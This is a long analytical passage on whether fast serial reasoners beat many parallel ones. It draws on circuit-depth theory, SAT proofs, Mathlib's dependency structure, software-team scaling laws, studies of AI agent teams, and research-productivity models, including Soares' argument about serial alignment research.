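If all four premises are true, there are some important problems that no feasible number of limited reasoners could solve by a deadline, but that a fast enough reasoner could. The premises are much easier to defend separately than together. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about 41%.

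### Conjecture, physics and ignorance

Researchers conjecture that some problems have no fast parallel method, but they have proved this only for restricted machines and black-box questions. If NC equals P, every problem in P has a fast parallel method, and the first premise is false for all of them.

Physics limits parallel speed-up whether or not the conjecture holds. Markov describes a 1998 argument by David Fisher based on the finite speed of signals. In time *t*, a signal on a flat chip covers a distance proportional to *t*, so the number of processors it can reach is proportional to *t*². Each processor does at most *t* steps, so at most about *t*³ steps can contribute to a result. A computation with a trillion steps therefore takes at least about 10,000 units of time on a flat chip, and about 1,000 in a three-dimensional machine, ignoring constants. Markov concludes that no physical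 machine can achieve the exponential speed-ups that are possible in theory for problems in NC.

This limit matters for chips, but distance does little to slow a group of human reasoners, because a message can reach the other side of the Earth in about a tenth of a second, less time than it takes to have a thought.

A more practical reply to the objection is that a group can use only the methods it knows. If a fast method for deduction exists but nobody has found it, the group is no better off than if none existed. But the group could look for one, and researchers can divide that search by trying different ideas.

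The theory counts a method as fast if it is in NC, which is also a poor guide to whether hiring more people will help. A task of a million one-minute steps takes nearly two years without a break. A parallel method that took √*n* rounds would cut this to 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours, and meet most deadlines, but the theory doesn't count such a method as fast. Markov points out that searching an ordered list is in NC, although parallel processors speed it up very inefficiently.

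### Ordinary cases and single questions

P-completeness concerns the worst instances of a problem, and the instances that researchers and engineers face may all be easy. Markov notes that industry has had great success with NP-complete problems, which probably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Engineers check chip designs and plan wiring by exploiting useful features of their particular instances or accepting approximate solutions.

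Some ordinary instances do resist parallel methods. Chip designers simulate a chip before it is manufactured, and this simulation is a form of circuit evaluation, the standard P-complete problem. According to Markov, attempts to sell parallel software for this task have failed for years, although many people find it obvious that the task should be easy to parallelise and academic papers report success. Companies sell expensive special-purpose hardware for the job instead. Markov thinks P-completeness explains the difficulty.

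That explanation is doubtful for a chip of typical width. Suppose a chip has a million gates in 20 layers and runs for a million clock ticks. Each tick starts from the result of the one before, so the simulation may need to work through 20 million layers in sequence. But each layer has 50,000 gates on average, so depth alone would allow a speed-up of up to 50,000 times. A more likely cause is the time processors spend exchanging results, which Markov himself blames for the small gains scientists have obtained from graphics processors.

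The theorems also describe how time grows with problem size, but most important questions have a fixed size. For a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular mathematical conjecture is true, the theory gives no lower limit, because a circuit that always outputs "yes" and one that always outputs "no" both have zero depth, and one of them is right. Circuit depth doesn't measure the difficulty of finding out which one.

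In the 1980s, Charles Bennett proposed a measure that applies to single objects. An object's logical depth is roughly the time that a program of nearly the shortest possible length takes to produce it. If a short program runs for a century before printing a number, the number is deep, unless another program of about the same length prints it sooner. No general procedure can compute logical depth, however. The measure also counts time on a single machine, so a fast parallel method might still produce a deep object.

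Many hard intellectual problems are probably not in P. Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method that is always much better than searching through candidates. This search is easy to divide among workers. A thousand people can check a thousand times as many candidates as one person, and so can one person working a thousand times as fast, but either gain covers only about ten more yes-or-no choices. Speed has an advantage over numbers only where each step depends on the one before, and P-completeness theory is about problems that one ordinary computer can solve quickly unless they are very large.

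### Approximation, libraries and insight

In a hypothetical design problem from Greenlaw and colleagues, a proof of P-completeness gives the employee in charge grounds to suggest that the company relax the problem so that it can be solved faster.

Markov warns that approximation gets around P-completeness only in rare cases. Approximation looks more promising when the serial method also gives only approximate answers, as in packing and scheduling. Much intellectual work is like this, since an engineer can accept any of many designs for a safe and affordable bridge. Mathematical proof leaves less room for error, because one wrong step in a thousand can leave the theorem unproved.

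Storing results is another way to avoid a long chain of steps. In *Cached Thoughts* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI safety, proposes programming a hundred billion processors that each run at only 100 steps per second by saving results and looking them up instead of recomputing them. He guesses that most human thinking consists of such look-ups, and adds that nobody thinks fast enough to work out the wisdom of a hunter-gatherer tribe from scratch in one lifetime.

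A library lets readers use the result of a chain of steps that took other people centuries. Its theorems and designs work like the table in Dymond and Tompa's simulation. If each one covers 100 steps, a reader can complete a chain of 10,000 steps with 100 look-ups.

But somebody has to run each chain before anyone can store its result, and no library can answer every possible question. Stored results shorten the time it takes to reach the edge of existing knowledge, but the premise still applies to the new steps beyond it. A fast reasoner can use the same library, so it keeps its advantage on those steps.

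Libraries also contain errors. Yudkowsky tells of a man who tried to remove his chimney by following a neighbour's advice, as he remembered it, to knock out the fireplace, let the bricks drop and repeat, with bad results. A comment on the essay suggests that 100 people could each rework ten things they take for granted. If one result in 100 turned out differently, the group would have checked 1,000 results and would need to discuss only ten. Stored results are easy to check in parallel even when they had to be produced serially, as with the published intermediate values of a hash chain.

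An insight can remove a chain of sequential steps altogether, as knowing the factors of *N* does for the maker of a time-lock puzzle. In a milder case, anyone who knows the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 can add the whole numbers from 1 to a million in three operations.

If a problem has no shallow method, no such formula can exist, because a lower bound on depth covers every method. For real problems, however, the only evidence is that nobody has found a shallow method. A group may have an advantage in looking for one, since only one member has to succeed. This advantage disappears if the insight comes only after years of preparation that nobody can divide, which is the view behind the claim that some research is serial.

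### The hundred-step rule

Many limited reasoners working together can't finish in time if the chain of dependent steps is too long, so the argument requires an estimate of the chain's length. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made such an estimate for the brain in 1982. Neurons can't fire much faster than about 100 times per second. Anything a person does in about a second, such as recognising a face or understanding a short sentence, can therefore take no more than about 100 steps that each depend on the one before. Billions of neurons can take part, but they have to work mostly in parallel.

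Recognition and language pose a serious objection to the idea that difficult thinking must be deep. Programmers found both very hard to automate, yet the brain handles them with a computation that is extremely wide and only about 100 steps deep. Each step is more powerful than a two-input gate, because a neuron can combine thousands of signals, but the chain is still short.

The same rate gives an upper limit for longer periods of thought. The last column of the table assumes a processor that does three billion steps per second, one after another.

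| Period of thought | Steps in a row, at most | Same number on the processor |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 100 | 33 nanoseconds |
| A working day of 8 hours | 2.9 million | 1 millisecond |
| A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year | 29 billion | 10 seconds |

A discovery that one person made alone in a lifetime of work can have needed at most about 29 billion consecutive neural steps. Most of these steps are probably part of quick acts of recognition and memory. If a deliberate thought takes about a second, a career allows at most 288 million thoughts.

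Chess shows that parallel processing can replace much serial search, but that it has limits. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that Garry Kasparov competed with IBM's Deep Blue while examining about two moves per second, a tiny fraction of the machine's rate. Yet later chess programs running on modest computers were far stronger than Kasparov.

### Handing the chain to a computer

A reasoner who can write a program can have a computer carry out a long chain of steps. Yudkowsky observed that a modern factory could not run a process with a million steps in a row, because it would take too long and cost too much. A conversation that continued without a pause for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about a trillion remarks. A computer processor can take more than a hundred trillion steps in a day.

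Repeated squaring is the most convincing example of a serial task, and a computer does it far faster than even a very fast reasoner could by hand. A number of 2,048 bits has 617 decimal digits, so squaring it by hand takes about 380,000 single-digit multiplications. At one per second this takes more than four days, not counting the additions or the division by *N*. A reasoner a million times as fast would need about 0.4 seconds per squaring. Bernard Fabrot's desktop computer, which solved Rivest's puzzle, did 780,000 squarings per second, making it about 300,000 times as fast as that reasoner. The program fits on a page and can be written without a long chain of reasoning.

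The formal results matter much less when people can delegate work to computers, because a single computer can solve every problem in P in polynomial time. An ordinary processor can evaluate a circuit made of a single chain of a trillion gates in a few minutes, if each gate takes one step. Such a problem would have to be far larger for a team with computers to be unable to solve it.

The argument could be restricted to chains in which each step needs judgement. A scientist reads a result, decides what it means and chooses the next question, and nobody can write a short program for that. Suppose a project needs 5,000 such judgements in sequence, each taking ten minutes. One person working eight hours a day would need 104 days. People working in shifts around the clock would need 35 days, if their notes pass on everything that matters. A reasoner ten times as fast, also working around the clock,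 would need three and a half days.

The formal theory has no unit for a judgement. A chain of 5,000 judgements is deep only if no one can combine several of them, guess some in advance or replace them with a calculation. Whether anyone can do so depends on the particular project.

### What depth would favour

If all four premises hold for some problem, reasoners who take steps faster or started earlier have the advantage. In the example, a relay that begins 32 days before the fast reasoner still finishes first. A slow reasoner can work through the same chain as a fast one and get the same answer later. Depth can therefore delay a result until it is no longer useful, but it can't permanently prevent ordinary reasoners with enough time and good notes from reaching it.

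This means that the argument does not support a claim about quality. To see how little depth alone would rule out, suppose people carried out the computations of a language model by hand. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 billion weights, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bounded the depth of one forward pass at 11,662 steps. If each person does one operation per second, Brent's bound gives the time per token, ignoring the time for passing numbers around:

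| People | Time for one token, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,700 years |
| 1 million | 18 hours |
| 1 billion | 3 hours and 15 minutes |

A billion people would need at most about 136 days to produce an answer of 1,000 tokens. They would produce exactly the model's answer, and none of them would need to understand the question. Yudkowsky made a similar point about one immortal person with an endless paper tape, who could in principle simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand. That person's own brain would still contain no representation of the mathematics.

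A reasoner's quality may thus differ from its speed mainly in the size of the steps. A reasoner who grasps in one thought what others must spell out in a thousand has fewer sequential steps to complete, even at the same pace. Showing that adding more reasoners can't make up for this would need a separate argument, for example that some steps require a reasoner to hold more in mind at once than any notes can convey efficiently. Lower bounds on circuit depth don't establish this, because it concerns memory and communication.

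In 1999, Kasparov played a game of chess against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote with advice from several strong young players. He won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky took the game as evidence that groups of people combine their abilities poorly, although the team played far better than its individual members. A member who analysed a position could not copy the resulting state of mind into a hundred others. Yudkowsky suggested that AI systems might scale better, since they could copy skills from one to another.

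Both sides had about the same time for each move, so longer thinking does not explain the result. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had read the team's discussions during the game, and acknowledged that this substantially weakens the evidence.

### Serial and parallel research time

Yudkowsky's 2013 essay, in which he made these remarks about chess, treats time as an economic resource that he calls "serial causal depth". Nobody could invent the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before the discovery of electricity. He noted that Intel had not doubled its research staff to produce new chip generations twice as fast, and inferred that the company expected its largest gains from discoveries that had to come after the current ones.

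He also proposed a test for what limits a field. If a laboratory closes at night so that its researchers can sleep, its work must be limited more by their thinking than by its instruments. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute of their equipment's time, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescopes. Theoretical mathematics is limited almost entirely by how fast people think. The test is rough, because a laboratory may also close at night to save money or because nobody wants to work then.

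Yudkowsky thought that science gains much more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. This would follow if discoveries form long chains, but he considered other explanations more plausible, such as bureaucracy, the slow acceptance of new ideas and a shortage of leading roles. He also saw that the explanations have opposite consequences for AI, since large numbers of AI researchers will run into the same limit if discoveries depend on one another, but may escape it if human institutions are the cause. He did not expect faster hardware to be a main driver of rapid AI progress, partly because the serial speed of processors had barely risen since 2004.

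His colleague Nate Soares applied the distinction to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares imagines that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people help.

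In the report's terms, the work is 1,000 years and the depth is 25 years. Forty people can finish in 25 years, the shortest possible time. Four take one long piece each, and the other 36 each do five short pieces in a row, which covers all 180. Adding a thousand more researchers would save no time. If AGI were 26 years away, anything that brought it two years closer would make success impossible, even if it also completed all the divisible work.

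Soares used this argument against researchers who advance AI capabilities and justify it by the benefits for alignment. He thinks that studying the behaviour of existing systems divides well among many people, but that finding the right concepts does not. He compares finding concepts to Einstein's development of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which he thinks took someone years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a new generation has to learn a flawed framework before one of its members can replace it.

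Several replies to the post challenge how far the distinction goes:

- Its examples come from mathematics and theory. Engineering is much more parallel, as the rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. The answer given in the same discussion is that engineers can divide a well-specified problem, while alignment researchers do not yet know what a solution would involve.
- Giving priority to serial work assumes that somebody can recognise it and assign people accordingly. If researchers learn what the serial problems are only by doing parallel work, the two kinds are hard to separate.
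- The model has no counterpart for building AGI. If that also has a serial part, capabilities research that only speeds up the divisible part hardly brings AGI closer.
- A complete theory may be unnecessary. Researchers could use methods that are good enough for present systems, and then use those systems to help develop methods for the next. One commenter calls this "alignment escape velocity".

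The last proposal is still sequential, because each generation of methods depends on the one before. It shortens the time only if the AI systems do some of the steps faster than people would, and it requires safety methods to stay ahead of the systems they apply to.

The 25-year figure also depends more on people than on the problem. If progress has to wait for a generation to grow up with a new framework, the delay comes from education and ageing. Yudkowsky made this point about the old saying that science advances as its opponents die. A reasoner that could learn a field in a week and abandon a bad framework without embarrassment might greatly shorten the wait, and so might better ways of training people.

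Soares has also argued that skilled alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many would not finish the job in a quarter of the time, because each new researcher pushes in a separate direction. But people working on separate ideas are not waiting for one another's results, so a failure to stack shows poor division of labour and not necessarily a long chain of dependent steps.

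Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the limit as one that better tools can change. It proposes that useful research effort is capped by whichever is scarcer, raw effort or the "parallelization technology" that lets people divide, coordinate and combine their work. To improve a robot factory, for example, engineers have to identify, build and test changes over several rounds, and extra staff can't remove the wait for each round's results. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once. Similarly, good coordination among AI agents lets one project use more computing power at the same time.

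On this view, a project's depth depends on its tools and can fall as they improve. Inventing the tools also takes research, some of which may have to be done in order.

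## Evidence from proofs, software and research teams

Extra workers usually speed up a real job less than in proportion to their number, because some steps have to wait for the results of others and workers spend time keeping one another informed. Waiting can make extra workers useless, but it can't make a job take longer than it would with one worker. Coordination can make it take longer, because messages, training and misunderstandings use up time that a single worker would spend on the job.

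Researchers can measure waiting separately from communication delays. Once a job is over, they can list which steps used the results of which others, then work out how fast an ideal team with instant communication could have done the same steps. Most studies instead compare teams of different sizes, which mixes the two causes.

### Proofs found by logic solvers

A SAT solver is a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In a 2011 competition, the best solvers for 32 processors were only about three times as fast, on average, as solvers using one, although the search looks easy to divide. The winners of the main parallel contest ran several solvers side by side with little or no communication between them.

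In *Resolution and Parallelizability* (2013), Katsirelos, Sabharwal and colleagues examined whether the proofs themselves were the obstacle to parallel solving. If no choice of values satisfies every statement, the solver has to prove it. The basic step combines two statements, such as "A or B" and "not A or B", into "B". Given "A or not B" and "not A or not B" as well, a second step yields "not B", and a third combines "B" and "not B" into a contradiction. This proof has three steps but a depth of two, since two workers could do the first two steps at the same time.

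Practical SAT solvers guess values until they reach a contradiction, then record a new statement that rules out the combination responsible. Katsirelos and colleagues counted each recorded statement as one step and modified a solver called Glucose to save the whole proof. They ran it on 300 unsatisfiable formulas from a 2012 competition, and it produced proofs for 164 of them within 5,000 seconds each. They dropped ten that took less than five seconds, which left 154.

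The proofs had bottlenecks. In one typical example, some levels of the chain contain thousands of statements and others only one. Everything after a single-statement level depends on that statement, so no processor can move on until one of them has derived it.

Dividing the number of steps by the depth gave possible speed-ups in the hundreds or thousands, far above those that solvers achieve. Katsirelos and colleagues therefore calculated how quickly a given number of processors could rebuild each proof if they knew its structure in advance and communication took no time. For a planning puzzle with about 100,000 steps, the speed-up was close to ideal up to about 64 processors and hardly grew beyond 1,024 processors. For one proof from cryptography, the speed-up was at most 100, and reaching that limit took more than 1,024 processors. They concluded that the proofs are often not very parallelisable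 beyond a few dozen processors.

These limits reflect only dependent steps, and they don't explain why 32 processors achieved a speed-up of only three. For the planning puzzle, the dependencies would have allowed a speed-up of nearly 32. Much of the gap probably comes from duplicated work, because the copies of a solver share only some of the statements they record. In the parallel solver that Katsirelos and colleagues built, each copy shared about 5%. Across the 154 formulas, the ideal speed-up on 1,024 processors correlated at 0.51 with the actual speed-up on eight, so it accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

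The study also measured only the proofs that a serial solver found. Other proofs of the same formulas may be shallower, but finding the shallowest one is impractical. Katsirelos and colleagues suggested designing solvers that look for proofs with more parallel structure, even if this makes them slower on one processor. This can't help much with some formulas, because every proof of the kind these solvers produce is deep. They constructed such formulas using the pebble game from the section on lower bounds.

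### Libraries of checked mathematics

Mathlib is the largest library of mathematics for the proof-checking program Lean. Lean records every earlier result that a proof uses, so the library contains a complete map of its dependencies. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed this map as it stood in February 2026, when it had 308,129 declarations, mostly theorems and definitions, and 8.4 million links between them.

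The longest chain of dependent declarations has only 84 links. If every declaration took the same time to write, a big enough team could in principle finish this very large library of mathematics about 3,600 times as fast as one person.

The figure counts each proof as one step, even a 500-line proof that may be a long chain of reasoning. It also describes the library after people have tidied it, not the order in which they discovered the results.

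The figure can also overstate how long people must wait, because using a theorem requires only its statement. About 44% of the links occur only inside proofs. If a plan lists the statements in advance, volunteers can prove the theorems in almost any order, even when a proof relies on a theorem nobody has proved yet. Several large Lean projects work from such plans, called blueprints. Writing the plan may be much harder to divide among people, since somebody has to think of the right statements first.

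Imports among the library's 7,563 files form a much longer chain, of 153 links. Before Lean can check a file, it has to check all the file's imports, even though a file typically uses only 1.6% of what an import makes available. If all files took equally long, an unlimited number of processors could check the library about 49 times as fast as one. The study reports 22.4, but the division it describes, of 7,563 files by a longest path of 161, gives 47. Some of this waiting comes from how people have sorted the theorems into files rather than from logic, and smaller files would reduce it.

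*FormaTheoria* (2026) shows the same structure while the work is under way. It describes AI agents that translate the theory of finite groups from published papers into Lean. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as editing a file, and reads the result before choosing the next. Most of the statements the agents needed were local and easy to separate. The hard part was finding the few long chains that connect these statements to the main theorems. The longest single run lasted 9.17 days.

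### Ten-minute turns

When reasoners work in relay, any time they lose compared with one person working without interruption is due to the handovers. Ought, a non-profit that studied how to build good reasoning from small contributions, tested relay work with programmers. Each had about ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, read what earlier participants had left in a shared document, and added notes for the next.

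At first, participants got as far as they could on the problem and left disorganized notes. Those who joined late faced a long document and found it hard to see what mattered. Mistakes were especially hard to find, because this often required understanding both the puzzle and someone else's code. Over time, participants developed a shorthand and shared strategies, such as deciding in advance what kind of result each part of the work should return. Some problems still seemed too large for anyone to understand in ten minutes.

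These are participants' impressions, and they don't show how much time the hand-overs added. Measuring that would require giving one programmer the same total time on similar puzzles. The improvement with practice suggests that part of the extra time comes from inexperience rather than the problems. Turns also have a minimum useful length, because better notes can't help if an idea takes longer to grasp than a turn lasts.

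Language models now run relays of this kind routinely. When the text an agent has produced gets too long, it writes a summary and continues from that, a step called compaction. The longest run in *FormaTheoria* used 3.5 billion tokens and included 606 compactions, with about 22 minutes of work between summaries on average. The run shows that an agent can work from notes through a long piece of formal mathematics, where Lean checks each result and the agent doesn't have to take its earlier work on trust, whereas Ought's programmers had no such check on one another's ideas.

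### Late projects and short schedules

Frederick Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He described two causes of poor speed-up. Some tasks must be done in order, and he compared these to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. Other tasks can be divided but require communication, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows much faster than the team, from three pairs among three people to 1,225 among 50.

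One of his examples is a 12-person-month job that three people plan to finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. If the rest was estimated correctly, nine person-months remain, so the three will finish at the end of month five. The manager adds two people at the start of month three. One of the original three spends that month training them, so the team completes only two person-months of work. At the start of month four, the five people have seven person-months of work left.

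On these figures alone, the larger team finishes after about 4.4 months, still earlier than the original team would. Adding people delays the project only if dividing the work among five people instead of three adds at least three person-months, through lost work and longer testing. Brooks expected this kind of extra work, but he also called his law a gross oversimplification. Apart from the training, his example contains no chain of dependent steps, so it is mainly about coordination.

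Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the company TRW, studied how far managers can shorten a schedule. His 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* used data on 63 completed projects. He later summarised the result as a rule that the normal schedule in months is 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months, and that no project can cut this by more than 25%.

| Effort (person-months) | Normal schedule (months) | Shortest schedule (months) |
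|---|---|---|
| 27 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| 216 | 15 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 18.8 |
| 8,000 | 50 | 37.5 |

A job that requires eight times the effort takes twice as long, even with as many people as it can use. In Boehm's model, shortening the schedule as much as possible takes about 23% more effort, so a job that would normally take 1,000 person-months needs an average of 66 people instead of 40 to finish six months sooner.

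Boehm's limit resembles depth, since it is a minimum time that extra staff can't reduce. But he derived it from the schedules of real projects, which include hiring, meetings, testing and design decisions that must come first. The data can't show how much each of these contributes to the minimum. The data also describe programmers of the 1960s and 1970s.

### Two programs written by agents

Teams of AI agents avoid some of this overhead. A new agent doesn't need a month of training, and a manager can start 50 of them in a minute. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes a test of such a team at the AI company Anthropic. Sixteen agents, all running Anthropic's Claude models, wrote a compiler for the programming language C from scratch. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build version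 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

At first the work was easy to divide because the agents had many small test programs, and each agent could pick a different failing test. But building Linux was a single large test. Every agent hit the same first error, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one.

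Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler that already handled Linux correctly. A new test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the error had to involve one of the selected files, so each agent could look for different errors in different files. Some errors remained that appeared only when two particular files were compiled together.

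The errors behind the stall were mostly independent. They looked like a chain of dependent steps because the test revealed only the first error, so nobody could see the second until somebody had fixed the first. A more informative test removed this apparent dependence. It helped that a correct compiler already existed for comparison. A program that does something new may have no such reference.

The other case is the translation of Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he did this with Claude agents and discloses that he works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun. According to *The Rustification of Bun*, he estimated that a small team would need a full year to do it by hand, with other development frozen. The agents took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public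 prices.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes some stages of the rewrite. Sumner divided the code into four working copies with 16 agents on each, and told the agents not to run Rust's build tool or any other slow command. They translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and each change received two reviews. Nothing compiled yet, so the agents then spent about 12 hours correcting some 1,600 errors, one component at a time.

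The translation was easy to divide because, like a Lean blueprint, the Zig program already defined what each part had to do. An agent could therefore translate one file before anyone had translated the files it relied on. Postponing compilation removed another source of waiting but produced a large batch of errors later. The translation took only about two of the project's 11 days, so by Amdahl's reasoning, even a thousand more agents at that stage could have saved at most those two days.

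If the small team had five people, a year's work would be 60 person-months, for which Boehm's rule gives a shortest schedule of about seven months. The agents were about 20 times faster than that, which shows that Boehm's minimum depended on his workers as well as on their tasks. The translation may still have had a chain of dependent steps, since agents write and test code much faster than people and so get through any chain sooner. The comparison also rests on Sumner's estimate of how long people would take, and translating an existing program is much easier to divide than designing one.

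### Agent teams with equal budgets

Carlini and Sumner each ran one project, with no comparison group. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams in a controlled study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave both the same tools, instructions and total number of steps, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks.

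The teams had four designs. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinating agent, decentralised ones let all the agents debate, and hybrid teams combined the two. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over the models, for four of the six sets.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team compared with one agent |
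|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% |
| Everyday office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% |

The last column shows relative changes, so a fall of 70% means a team completed 17% of the planning tasks instead of 56.8%. On the other two task sets, software repair and command-line use, the changes ranged from −19% to +2%.

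Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how well the tasks divide. For a question about a company merger, different agents could look at regulation, finances and other matters at the same time, while a single agent ran out of steps before covering them all. Making an object in Minecraft requires first finding the recipe, then moving the materials, then crafting. A single agent did this in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although both were available immediately, and used up its steps on messages.

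This example contains a chain of only three steps, which one agent can easily complete. The chain explains why a team can't do better than one agent, but not why it does worse. Coordination messages can't be the whole explanation either, because the worst planning results came from independent teams, whose members exchanged no messages. Teams that did communicate lost between 39% and 50%. Independent agents had fewer steps each, and nothing chose the best of their answers. Under an equal budget, splitting the steps can itself hurt performance, because four agents with five steps each can't complete a chain of ten unless they pass on their progress.

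The study measures success and not time, so it can't show whether teams finish sooner. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance wherever a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, and this is hard to separate from the effect of divisibility. Financial analysis, for example, was divisible, but single agents also did badly on it and had a lot of room to improve. The study's statistical model accounts for only 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. The AI models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones might waste fewer steps on unnecessary messages.

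*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varied the size of teams of agents that build web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. If the total stayed the same, tokens per agent would keep falling. The rise means that each additional agent added more tokens to the total than the average agent was using. Tokens per agent measure coordination overhead rather than speed, so a team of 20 might still finish soonest, but it would use more tokens for every minute it saved.

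### More researchers and the pace of research

In research, a large group can also lose time because several people do the same thing. Economists usually include this in a single number. Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that the rate at which researchers produce new ideas is proportional to

*L*^λ × *A*^φ,

where *L* is the number of researchers and *A* is the stock of existing ideas. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce ideas twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many. Jones explained values below 1 by duplication, when researchers independently find the same thing. The other exponent, φ, describes whether earlier ideas make new ones easier or harder to find.

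Estimates of λ vary widely. Samuel Kortum reported in 1993 that studies of patents and research spending gave values between 0.1 and 0.6, which means that ten times the spending would produce between 1.3 and 4 times as many patents. Patent counts are a rough measure of ideas, since one patent may be trivial and another may cover years of work.

Long-run growth alone can't determine λ. If the number of researchers grows steadily, Jones's formula implies that ideas eventually grow at λ/(1 − φ) times that rate. Suppose researchers increase by 4% a year and ideas by 2%. These rates fit λ = 1 with φ = −1 (no duplication, but ideas get steadily harder to find) and λ = 0.5 with φ = 0 equally well.

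Research on computer chips has the same problem. Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the usual pace took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If λ is 1, research productivity fell by a factor of 18. If λ is 0.5, 18 times as many researchers provide only about 4.2 times as much useful effort, so productivity fell by a factor of 4.2 and duplication accounts for the rest. Either way, the 18-fold increase doesn't measure how much of the work had to wait for earlier discoveries.

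Models of how AI might speed up its own development include the same exponent, usually under the name of a parallelisation penalty. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could automate research used 0.7 as its central value. The choice matters little for small increases but greatly for large ones:

| Number of researchers multiplied by | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3.2 | 5 |
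| 1,000 | 8 | 32 | 126 |
| 1,000,000 | 63 | 1,000 | 15,800 |

The penalty applies to the number of researchers, but it is less clear that it should apply to their speed. Suppose a company runs 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, and each thinks 30 times as fast. Treating them as 900 times as many researchers, with λ = 0.5, gives progress 30 times as fast. Applying the penalty only to the number of agents gives progress 30 × √30, or about 164, times as fast. The second calculation assumes that nothing else slows the agents down, but in practice they would have to wait for each round of experiments, which takes just as long however fast they think.

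Under a formula of this kind, with any λ above zero, enough researchers can also make progress arbitrarily fast, whereas a chain of dependent steps limits the speed. The two are hard to distinguish using data from small groups. If 5% of the work is serial, Amdahl's law predicts a speed-up of 6.9 for ten researchers, and so does an exponent of 0.84. For a thousand researchers, the exponent predicts about 330, but Amdahl's law predicts only 19.6. Estimates from past growth in the number of researchers are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a thousandfold increase within a few years.
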